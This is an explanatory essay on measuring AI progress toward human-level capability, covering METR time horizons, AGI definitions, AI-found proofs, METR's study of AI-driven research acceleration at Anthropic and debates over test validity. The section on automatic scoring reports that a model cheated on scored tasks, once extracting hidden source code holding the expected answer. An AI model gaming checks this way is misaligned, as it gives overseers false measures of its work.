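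In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) raises a different problem with the trend. METR's formula treats every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans as the same increase in difficulty. Fithian dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This feature of the tasks may explain some of the rapid growth in horizons while they were between 2 and 30 minutes, but it can't explain growth since then.

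### Automatic scoring and cheating

A program scores every task in the original suite, so the suite excludes work whose quality is a matter of judgement. The tasks also involve no other people, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for how much they departed from these conditions, and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the others. Code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to maintainers, and METR has since reported that scores drop substantially when someone judges the whole result instead of running a program on it.

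Models can also cheat on automatically scored tasks. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert reports that the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR endorsed none of these figures. The 11-hour figure is the fairest guide to what an employer would get, though it probably understates what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

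The November update added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same models can complete a week of programming, so a long time horizon on checkable work is poor evidence about work without a clear right answer.

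Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR-style time horizons are far longer than those AI reaches in companies' own work. Naam compared METR-style horizons estimated from Epoch's index with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI. The in-house horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For the same models, the estimated 80% horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. The best models of September 2026 had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 177 times Google's.

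The larger ratios compare different models, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer. Much of even these gaps may come from how human time is measured. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's code as the staff who maintained it. If OpenAI's figures refer to the time its own staff would need, that difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold. The correction is rough because METR's contractors fixed only a handful of problems. Some in-house requests may also have been impossible for anyone to complete, an objection that Naam discusses. The remaining gap is still too large to treat a METR horizon as the length of job one can safely hand over to AI at work.

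### Which horizon equals a human worker

There is no agreed time horizon at which an AI counts as human-level. Kwa and colleagues use one month of work, or 167 hours, as a reference point. A new employee takes roughly a month to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might learn the background to a job as a new employee does. They also cite AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI that outperformed most knowledgeable people on month-long tasks would surpass humans at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. But Ngo's standard covers all kinds of intellectual work, while a one-month horizon on METR's suite would cover only software and research tasks, at a 50% success rate.

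Human performance doesn't provide a clear benchmark either. METR calculated a time horizon for its human testers as it did for the models, and got around 1.5 hours, even though the testers could spend up to eight hours on a task. By that standard, o3 had already overtaken skilled professionals in 2025. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure too low because the pay scheme rewarded people for guessing or for giving up early and moving on to another task, and because some lacked the right expertise. This is reasonable, but it means that the comparison with people depends on how METR paid them.

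A task's measured length also depends on how well the person being timed knows the job. One problem in METR's code took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. METR advises reading its horizons as the time needed by a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work, let alone take over the job.

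Kwa and colleagues observe that an AGI able to do every task that human experts can, with at least a 50% success rate on each, would have an infinite 50% horizon. A finite horizon, whether a month or ten years, means that the model's success rate still falls as tasks get longer. But METR could never observe an infinite horizon, because a model that had one would pass even the longest tasks in METR's suite, and a model with a horizon only somewhat longer than those tasks would look much the same.

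## Open-ended research as a test

METR's tasks have a stated goal and, in most cases, a program that scores the result, but research usually has neither. A biologist may start with a question as vague as why certain cells die early, and there is no answer key because nobody knows the answer yet. Scientists also have to choose the problem. Most questions are trivial or hopeless, and a scientist who picks a bad one can work for years without making a mistake and still find nothing useful.

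Open-ended research is a natural way to distinguish tools from human-level systems. A person using a tool sets the goal and checks the result, however long the tool works in between. A system that picked worthwhile problems and could tell when it had solved them would do both jobs itself. But testers have no answer key for this kind of research, so they need another way to recognise good work.

### What a company would give up

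The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones by what an AI could replace, which avoids grading research. An AI counts as an Automated Coder (AC) if a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) if, roughly, a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when such milestones will arrive, summarizes AC as "full automation of coding".

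Engineers mostly build and run experiments that somebody else has chosen, while researchers also decide which experiments are worth running. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would have to make those decisions, so it could not easily be a tool, whereas an automated coder (AC) still could.

Neither definition uses a benchmark score. A company making the choice would have to consider everything its staff do, including things nobody has written a test for, such as noticing halfway through that an experiment is pointless. But no company actually faces the choice, so somebody has to estimate what it would do.

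Figures from Google DeepMind show how hard that is. In October 2026 the lab reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). If the lab had to choose between its engineers and its AI, the AI alone could make only the other 12% of changes. The lab would do better to keep the engineers unless they could manage less than 12% of the current work without AI. So an AI that made engineers more than about eight times as fast might count as an AC even though people still guided most of what it wrote. This treats all changes as equally valuable, and the ones AI completes alone are probably easier.

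Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is an AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition compares abilities directly, but it implies a similar choice, since an employer who could afford a TED-AI could give up the expert and lose almost nothing in mental work. It is much broader than SAR, because an AI could outdo every AI researcher and still be a mediocre lawyer. Such an AI would be a SAR but not human-level by most of the definitions covered so far. Like Aguirre's full AGI, a TED-AI would be more capable than any single person.

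### Rediscovering relativity

Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* describes an "Einstein test" proposed by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. Developers would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," Hassabis said.

The idea is clever because the examiner knows the answer and the machine should not have seen it. That second condition is hard to guarantee, because digital libraries contain later editions and misdated books, and a few stray pages on curved space would spoil the result. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on. The machine might fail for lack of training text even if it had the ability.

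The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier than it seems. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable in 1907, and in 1911 he predicted that the sun's gravity would bend starlight. A model trained up to 1911 could have read both papers, so it would not have to discover that gravity was the problem to work on. It would still have to find the mathematics, which took Einstein four more years and help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann.

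The wording of the prompt could take away the machine's remaining choice of problem. An examiner who asks for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity has already picked the problem. Asking only for a breakthrough in physics avoids this, but the machine might then produce ten thousand theories, one of them Einstein's, and someone with hindsight would pick it out. A fair version would limit the number of attempts and require the machine to say which of its theories it believed and why.

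The Einstein test is too strict as a criterion for human-level AI, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed it. It is also too lenient, because passing would show extraordinary skill in one subject but not the breadth that both Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues require. In the same report, Hassabis complains that current systems lack consistent generality across domains, and a single discovery would not show that a system had it.

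### The proofs of autumn 2026

An unsolved problem makes a cleaner test because no document contains the answer. In autumn 2026, AI solved several such problems in mathematics, including three that were among the best known in their fields.

| Problem | What the proof established | Who posed the question |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | A precise pattern in how prime numbers are distributed | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 |
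| VP ≠ VNP | Some simple-looking formulas need impractically many additions and multiplications | Leslie Valiant, late 1970s |
| Existence half of the Yang–Mills problem | The theory of the strong nuclear force's carriers is mathematically well defined | Mathematical physicists; a Millennium Prize problem since 2000 |

People chose all three problems long before the AI systems existed. They had also established that the problems were worth solving, which can take a field decades. The systems had to work out how to solve them. That is more open-ended than it may sound, because a long proof depends on intermediate results that nobody has listed. The prover has to guess which of them are both true and useful, so in this limited sense the systems did choose problems.

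Humans contributed most to the groundwork. OpenAI released its Yang–Mills proof on 26 October, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Their objection reduces the machine's share of the achievement but still leaves it some, since human experts had access to the same work and had not finished the proof. Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that the other half of the prize problem, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November.

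People also had to decide what the proofs meant. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of definitions, but not that the definitions capture what mathematicians or physicists had in mind, which is one reason a machine-checked proof still needs expert readers.

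This ability is much less certain to carry over to research without a checker. It may, because inventing a proof takes originality, persistence and a sense of which ideas are promising, all of which a scientist needs. But a proof checker works instantly and reliably, so a developer can let a model attempt millions of problems and reinforce whatever worked. Nobody has a program that can tell whether a research question is interesting, so a model's choice of questions may improve more slowly than its proofs.

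The limited evidence so far favours the pessimists. In METR's November update, staff found no use for the AI tests that models designed, although the same models could program for a week. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" of this kind between verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Anthropic provides a more direct comparison. It published a proof of VP ≠ VNP in November, but METR's study of the company up to late October found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers did describe "signs of life" that suggested to them such contributions might come soon.

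### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

That study tested research another way, by looking at what it produces. An AI company's research produces better models, so if AI is doing a useful share of the work, models should improve faster than they used to. This test doesn't require anyone to grade individual research ideas.

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic had invited METR into the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the amount of computation used to train models), staff numbers and use of AI. METR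 took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence for this is mainly benchmark trends, which vary considerably with the method.

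| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's figures for its earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the improvement since then and weaken the main finding. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison with them understates its progress and the main finding would still hold.

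METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that is right and the pace has doubled, Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

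Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. The missing material includes measures of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and describe what kind of evidence was missing, so the assessment is considerably more credible than a company's word alone, though still well short of a result that others could reproduce.

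### What "twice as fast" measures

The index in the table is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Averaging raw scores would not work, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models take all of them. Epoch instead assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

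expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons, but with difficulty estimated from the scores instead of from human working time. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that have no benchmark in common can then be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both.

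"Twice as fast" means that *C* rises by twice as many points per year, but the size of a point is a convention. Raising a score from 50% to 73% and then from 73% to 88% count as equal progress on the index. Someone who thought the second step was harder, or less useful, could assign it a different number of points and get a different acceleration from the same scores.

Saturation makes this worse. On the curve, going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%, so a few badly written questions can greatly change a model's position. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The index also covers only tasks that somebody can score. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the finding applies to more complex work. The study therefore measures the effects of open-ended research only through models' performance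 on closed tasks.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

An AI company's models can start improving faster because the company has found a better way to train them, whether or not AI helped to find it. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, thinks this may be what happened at Anthropic. On Epoch's public index, the best models overall began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and most of that change was due to OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024, but they sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. On this reading, large-scale reasoning training doubled each company's rate of improvement once, and it did so later at Anthropic. Nobody credited the earlier doubling to AI coding agents, which were not yet good enough.

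This explanation fits the public data well. METR's finding about compute doesn't rule it out, because a company can move to a more productive kind of training without its total compute growing any faster. But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model in early 2025, so the explanation works only if Anthropic expanded the method much later than it adopted it. A bigger difficulty is METR's judgement that AI is the main reason for the current pace, though METR's grounds for it are redacted, so the public can't assess them.

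In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the data from public models alone could fit one sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, since including the latest one raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the pace has fallen back, but a weak one to nostalgebraist, who agrees that Anthropic has been moving faster ever since and disputes only the cause.

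Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress in the same October report that gave the 88% figure. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

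The two statements are hard but not impossible to reconcile. AI might do a lot of the work while progress stays on trend, if each advance is harder to find than the last and AI is making up the difference. Kavukcuoglu could also have meant gains that came after the October report. The report is the better evidence because it rests on a measured trend, while the interview gives no figure. The report also shows that having AI write most of a company's code is not enough to speed up its research noticeably. It would take a common index and access to both companies' internal models to tell whether Anthropic is ahead of Google in this respect or only measures progress differently.

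### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study and did not see the unredacted version.

Cotra starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on how much computation its training uses and how efficiently. Better algorithms act as "compute multipliers" because they get the same result from less computation. Suppose that growth in compute and better algorithms each supplied half of the earlier progress, and that the pace of progress then doubles from 1 to 2. If compute keeps growing as before, it contributes 0.5 to the new pace, so algorithms have to contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If algorithms had supplied two thirds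 of the earlier progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computers on which to run experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. She raises this to roughly 10 because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and each new one takes more work. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 from internal models.

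The agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the same calculation would give a factor of about 3 to 5, instead of 4 to 9, before the last adjustment. People are also not very reliable at estimating how long their work would have taken without help. And the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't be evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation.

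Even a factor of 10 would not make these models Superhuman AI Researchers. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. In that comparison, the human researcher still chooses what to try and judges the results, whereas the SAR criterion concerns what the AI could do without that person. An AI company could therefore double its pace with systems that remain at the tool level.

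### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a formal threshold for when research by AI becomes dangerous enough to need extra precautions. The policy's current version took effect in July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold.

The first is a replacement criterion much like SAR. A single model would have to be able to replace a company's whole research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, whereas SAR compares the AI with the world's best and sets no cost limit. In the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model did not seem close to meeting this criterion.

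Under the second, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, models improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the company's best extended period without such help. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed progress up further if it continues.

An earlier wording described compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic revised it after readers pointed out that it could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In Cotra's simple model, which assumes algorithms supply half of progress, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only about 20%.

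Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, since METR had found that the pace of progress had about doubled and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Her reading is reasonable but depends on the baseline. METR compared the current pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained progress without much help from AI. In its August risk report, Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up of 2025 had come from factors other than AI. If that faster period is the baseline, the pace would have to be double what it was then. Whether the period was long enough to count as "sustained" is a matter of judgement.

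The evaluators were more cautious about the summer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had reported acceleration of less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same report. The difference of 0.03 between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the measurements alone could not have settled whether the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking they had not crossed it by then.

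Anthropic announced on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. Eight days earlier it had written that it "may imminently meet" it. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. There is a good reason to allow expectations, because a benchmark trend shows faster research only after the research is finished, and a company that waited for proof would take its precautions late. But Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind the decision, and it doesn't specify in the filing which models it has in mind or how fast it expects them to improve. Anthropic is also the judge of whether the rule governing its conduct applies, much as OpenAI's board was under the original contract with Microsoft.

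Meeting the threshold does not commit Anthropic to stop or slow down. According to Zinner, the company plans to record critical development work and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended, and risk reports that outsiders will review. The policy contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

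## Arguments over whether any test is decisive

Anthropic could announce that it had met its research threshold because it wrote the rule and judges the result. Nobody has that authority over human-level AI, so people can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether it exists. Some think it already does and that critics keep raising the standard. Others doubt that any test could settle the question, either in principle or because real tests are so flawed. Still others think the answer matters much less than AI's effects on the world.

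### The claim that human-level AI is already here

The best-known argument that human-level AI has arrived is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in Nature in February. Philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks wrote it with computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing test experiments). They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

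Chen and colleagues argue that a fair comparison with people wouldn't require a machine to be perfect at anything or competent at everything, since no person is. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and they argue that the same evidence should count for a machine. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but point out that we don't need one to tell that a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

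Chen and colleagues use three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for UC San Diego. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third can't be a requirement because hardly any human reaches it.

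The comparison with individual people is the best part of this argument. Aguirre's full AGI and the AI Futures Project's TED-AI both require more than any one person can do, and it is odd to call a standard "human-level" if every human fails it. The argument is weaker on which human abilities count. In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story notes that the definition refers to what humans can do, yet Chen and colleagues dismiss the requirement of a body as bias in favour of humans. They could fix this by excluding bodily skills, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but their claim would then be narrower than the headline claim.

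They treat autonomy the same way, arguing that an oracle that only answered questions would still be intelligent, so a model need not set its own goals. Will Conner replies, also on Daily Nous, that *general* intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations. Both sides agree that the models of early 2026 typically acted only when a user gave them a task. They disagree about whether the definition should include autonomy. Aguirre's definition includes it, but the one by Morris and colleagues does not.

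### Whether the mechanism matters

Several critics object to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. Vannacci (2026), in a letter to Nature titled *AI and the human mind*, argues that language models are less mysterious than people because engineers built them and know their operating principle, the statistical prediction of the next piece of text. Vannacci holds that this principle is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

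No program could meet that condition, because a program and the machine running it account for everything it does. By the same standard, people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Developers also can't work out which problems a model can solve just from knowing that it predicts text, so they still have to test it.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better argument from mechanism on Daily Nous. He repeats Block's point about the lookup table and adds a comparison with fruit. You can normally tell at a glance that something in a grocery store grew on a plant, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations. How a thing came about is relevant evidence, and using it is not bias.

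Maudlin is right that a system's origins matter when an examiner infers one ability from another. GPT-5, for example, scored full marks in mathematics and zero for memory. But if the examiner has tested an ability directly, knowing that the system is a language model gives no reason to doubt that ability, so the objection weakens as tests cover more abilities.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give the longest published reply in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that Chen and colleagues replace this with high scores on tests. They also describe an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold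 judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

That experiment gives testers a practical reason to examine mechanism, since two judges who agree on easy cases for different reasons are likely to disagree on hard ones, and testers can check whether they do. Other evidence in the reply is less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but productivity depends on how widely employers adopt AI as well as on what it can do. They also attribute AI's solutions to open mathematical problems mainly to rapid searching and recombining of existing techniques, but they wrote before the proofs of autumn 2026, which are much harder to explain this way.

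### Whether critics keep raising the bar

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* paraphrases the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's explanation for why such claims meet resistance. Whenever machines reach an ability that had seemed uniquely human, he argues, people downgrade it to something mechanical and redraw the border of "real intelligence." Chess lost much of its standing as a sign of thought after Deep Blue won in 1997. GPT-4 later scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test, to little public excitement. A friend of the article's writer thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or even superhuman.

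The friend is probably right about 1995, but first impressions are a poor guide. In 1995, everyone people had met who could converse fluently about science was human and could also do many other things. Chess had seemed a good test for a similar reason, until Deep Blue showed that a machine could win by searching huge numbers of positions without being able to do anything else. Dropping chess from the criteria after that was a correction, because people had learned something about what chess requires.

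Some early standards were also very high. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would grease a car, play office politics and have a fight, according to Scientific American's earlier article on AGI's finish line. The "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Nilsson's 2005 employment test included cleaners. Anyone who now leaves out physical work is lowering those standards, perhaps for good reasons.

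Even so, the complaint is fair when applied to critics who never say what would change their minds. In 2002, Kapor said what would change his when he and Kurzweil agreed on the rules of their bet. Once a critic has specified the tasks, the comparison group and the pass mark, neither the critic nor a company that would profit from announcing AGI can easily change the standard.

### What *The Relativity of AGI* proves

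A bar that someone has fixed in advance might still be arbitrary. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that it has to be, because "A is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone adds four other things. The full statement is

AGI(*A* | *T*, μ, Π, *B*)

- *A* is the system.
- *T* is the set of tasks it might face.
- μ is the mix of tasks, giving each one a probability of coming up.
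- Π is the scoring rule, with scores from 0 to 1.
- *B* is the budget, including computation, memory, practice and time.

To count as an AGI, the system must satisfy nine axioms, which cover breadth, learning within a task, transfer between tasks, combining tasks, robustness to small changes, autonomy, use of tools, accurate confidence and respect for constraints. The breadth axiom is the simplest. With a pass mark θ and a tolerated failure rate δ, it requires that

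P(score on a random task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Majumdar's first theorem is that the verdict can depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose a system passes 95% of office tasks and 40% of household tasks, and the breadth axiom requires an overall pass rate of at least 90%. The system's overall pass rate is 0.40 + 0.55*w*, where *w* is the share of office tasks, so it meets the axiom only if the examiner draws at least about 91% of the tasks from the office.

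An examiner could avoid choosing a mix of tasks by requiring a good average on every possible mix, but every human would fail that test too. One possible mix consists entirely of the test-taker's worst task, so this requirement applies the lowest-score rule for exam batteries to single tasks.

Majumdar then claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix can overturn a verdict. The proof doesn't support this. It replaces a share η of the mix with a task the system fails, and it works only when η is larger than the tolerated failure rate. In general, the change has to be bigger than the system's safety margin. A system that fails 5% of tasks when the rule allows 10% will keep passing unless at least five percentage points of the mix change. Only a system right at the threshold is as fragile as Majumdar suggests. A later theorem on robustness has a similar flaw, since its proof works only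 if the rule tolerates no failures.

Majumdar shows that no program can certify AGI. The result follows from Rice's theorem, a 1953 theorem about what computers can work out from a program's code. Suppose a certifier could read any system's code and always answer correctly whether the system was an AGI. For any program P, one could build a system that first runs P and, when P finishes, behaves exactly like a known AGI. If P never finishes, the system never does anything and is not an AGI. The certifier's answer would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes, and Turing proved that no general method can determine this for every program.

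This argument rules out a single procedure that is right about every conceivable system. An examiner could still judge a particular system correctly, just as programmers can often prove that a given program finishes although no method works for all programs. The argument also relies on a system that may run P for as long as it takes, but Majumdar's own definition includes a time limit. With a fixed limit and a finite list of tasks, an examiner could in principle run the system on every task and count the passes.

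In practice, examiners test a sample. If a system fails 50 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the chosen mix, its true failure rate is probably between about 4% and 6.5%, well below a limit of 10%. Majumdar is right that no finite sample could settle the question for every mix, because some systems will always be too close to the limit. But sampling sacrifices only certainty, which exams for people have never provided either.

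Majumdar also concludes that an AI cannot certify its own generality, so plans for self-improvement that rely on such a certificate make no sense. But a laboratory only needs to know whether the new model does better than the old one at the work it cares about. Majumdar calls forecasts of AGI "category errors" because no single event makes a system an AGI for every mix of tasks. That is a good objection to a forecast that gives only a date, but not to one that also specifies the tasks and the score.

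### How tests fail in practice

Ordinary flaws in tests are a bigger problem than undecidability. A high score means little without construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical benchmarks by Gu and colleagues, who found that models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable when the questions changed slightly. If a model can answer a question about a patient without the information the question depends on, its score can't measure how well it uses that information.

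*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an older example in which patients were at risk. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the validation partly measured whether doctors had already spotted the infection.

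Test questions can also leak into training data. *MathArena* (Balunović et al., 2025) tested models on mathematics contests soon after they were held, before the problems could have spread online. The models did suspiciously well by comparison on AIME 2024, an American school contest whose questions had been public for longer, and the paper reported strong signs that models had seen them in training. Such a leak raises a score but doesn't necessarily account for all of it. A model that can solve 60% of new problems and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test will score 68%. The best models in the study also did well on new contests.

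Developers can also train or select a model for one particular test. In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had earned the ranking with an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version it released came 32nd when LMArena ranked it. Even without such tuning, votes on single answers would be weak evidence of whether a model could do a job.

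Each of these flaws has a remedy, though the remedies have drawbacks. Testers can remove the crucial information from a question and check that scores collapse. They can write new questions or keep them private, as Burnell and colleagues propose, but outsiders then can't check whether the private questions are any good. They can insist on testing the released version. None of this guarantees construct validity, which someone has to establish by comparing scores with performance on the real task.

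Leaks and tuning mostly push scores up, so they give more reason to doubt a high score than a low one. Low scores can mislead for other reasons, as when the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup discarded a model's earlier reasoning. Leaked answers also can't explain how a model solved an open problem, since nobody had an answer to leak. The practical objections justify discounting particular results, especially scores that developers report for their own models on old public benchmarks, but they don't show that a careful test is impossible.

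### Whether the threshold matters

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that very little would follow if a system passed a carefully built test. With the first nuclear weapons, an explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb changed world politics almost at once. They expect AGI to have neither such a clear sign of success nor such an immediate effect.

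Definitions of AGI can refer to a system's effects, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests. Effects depend on the world as much as on the system. However capable an AI is, for example, it can't do the whole job of a medical researcher if society won't let it run large experiments on people. Internal workings are hard to observe. Behaviour in tests is easy to measure, but developers then optimise for the tests, and the resulting systems may not be useful.

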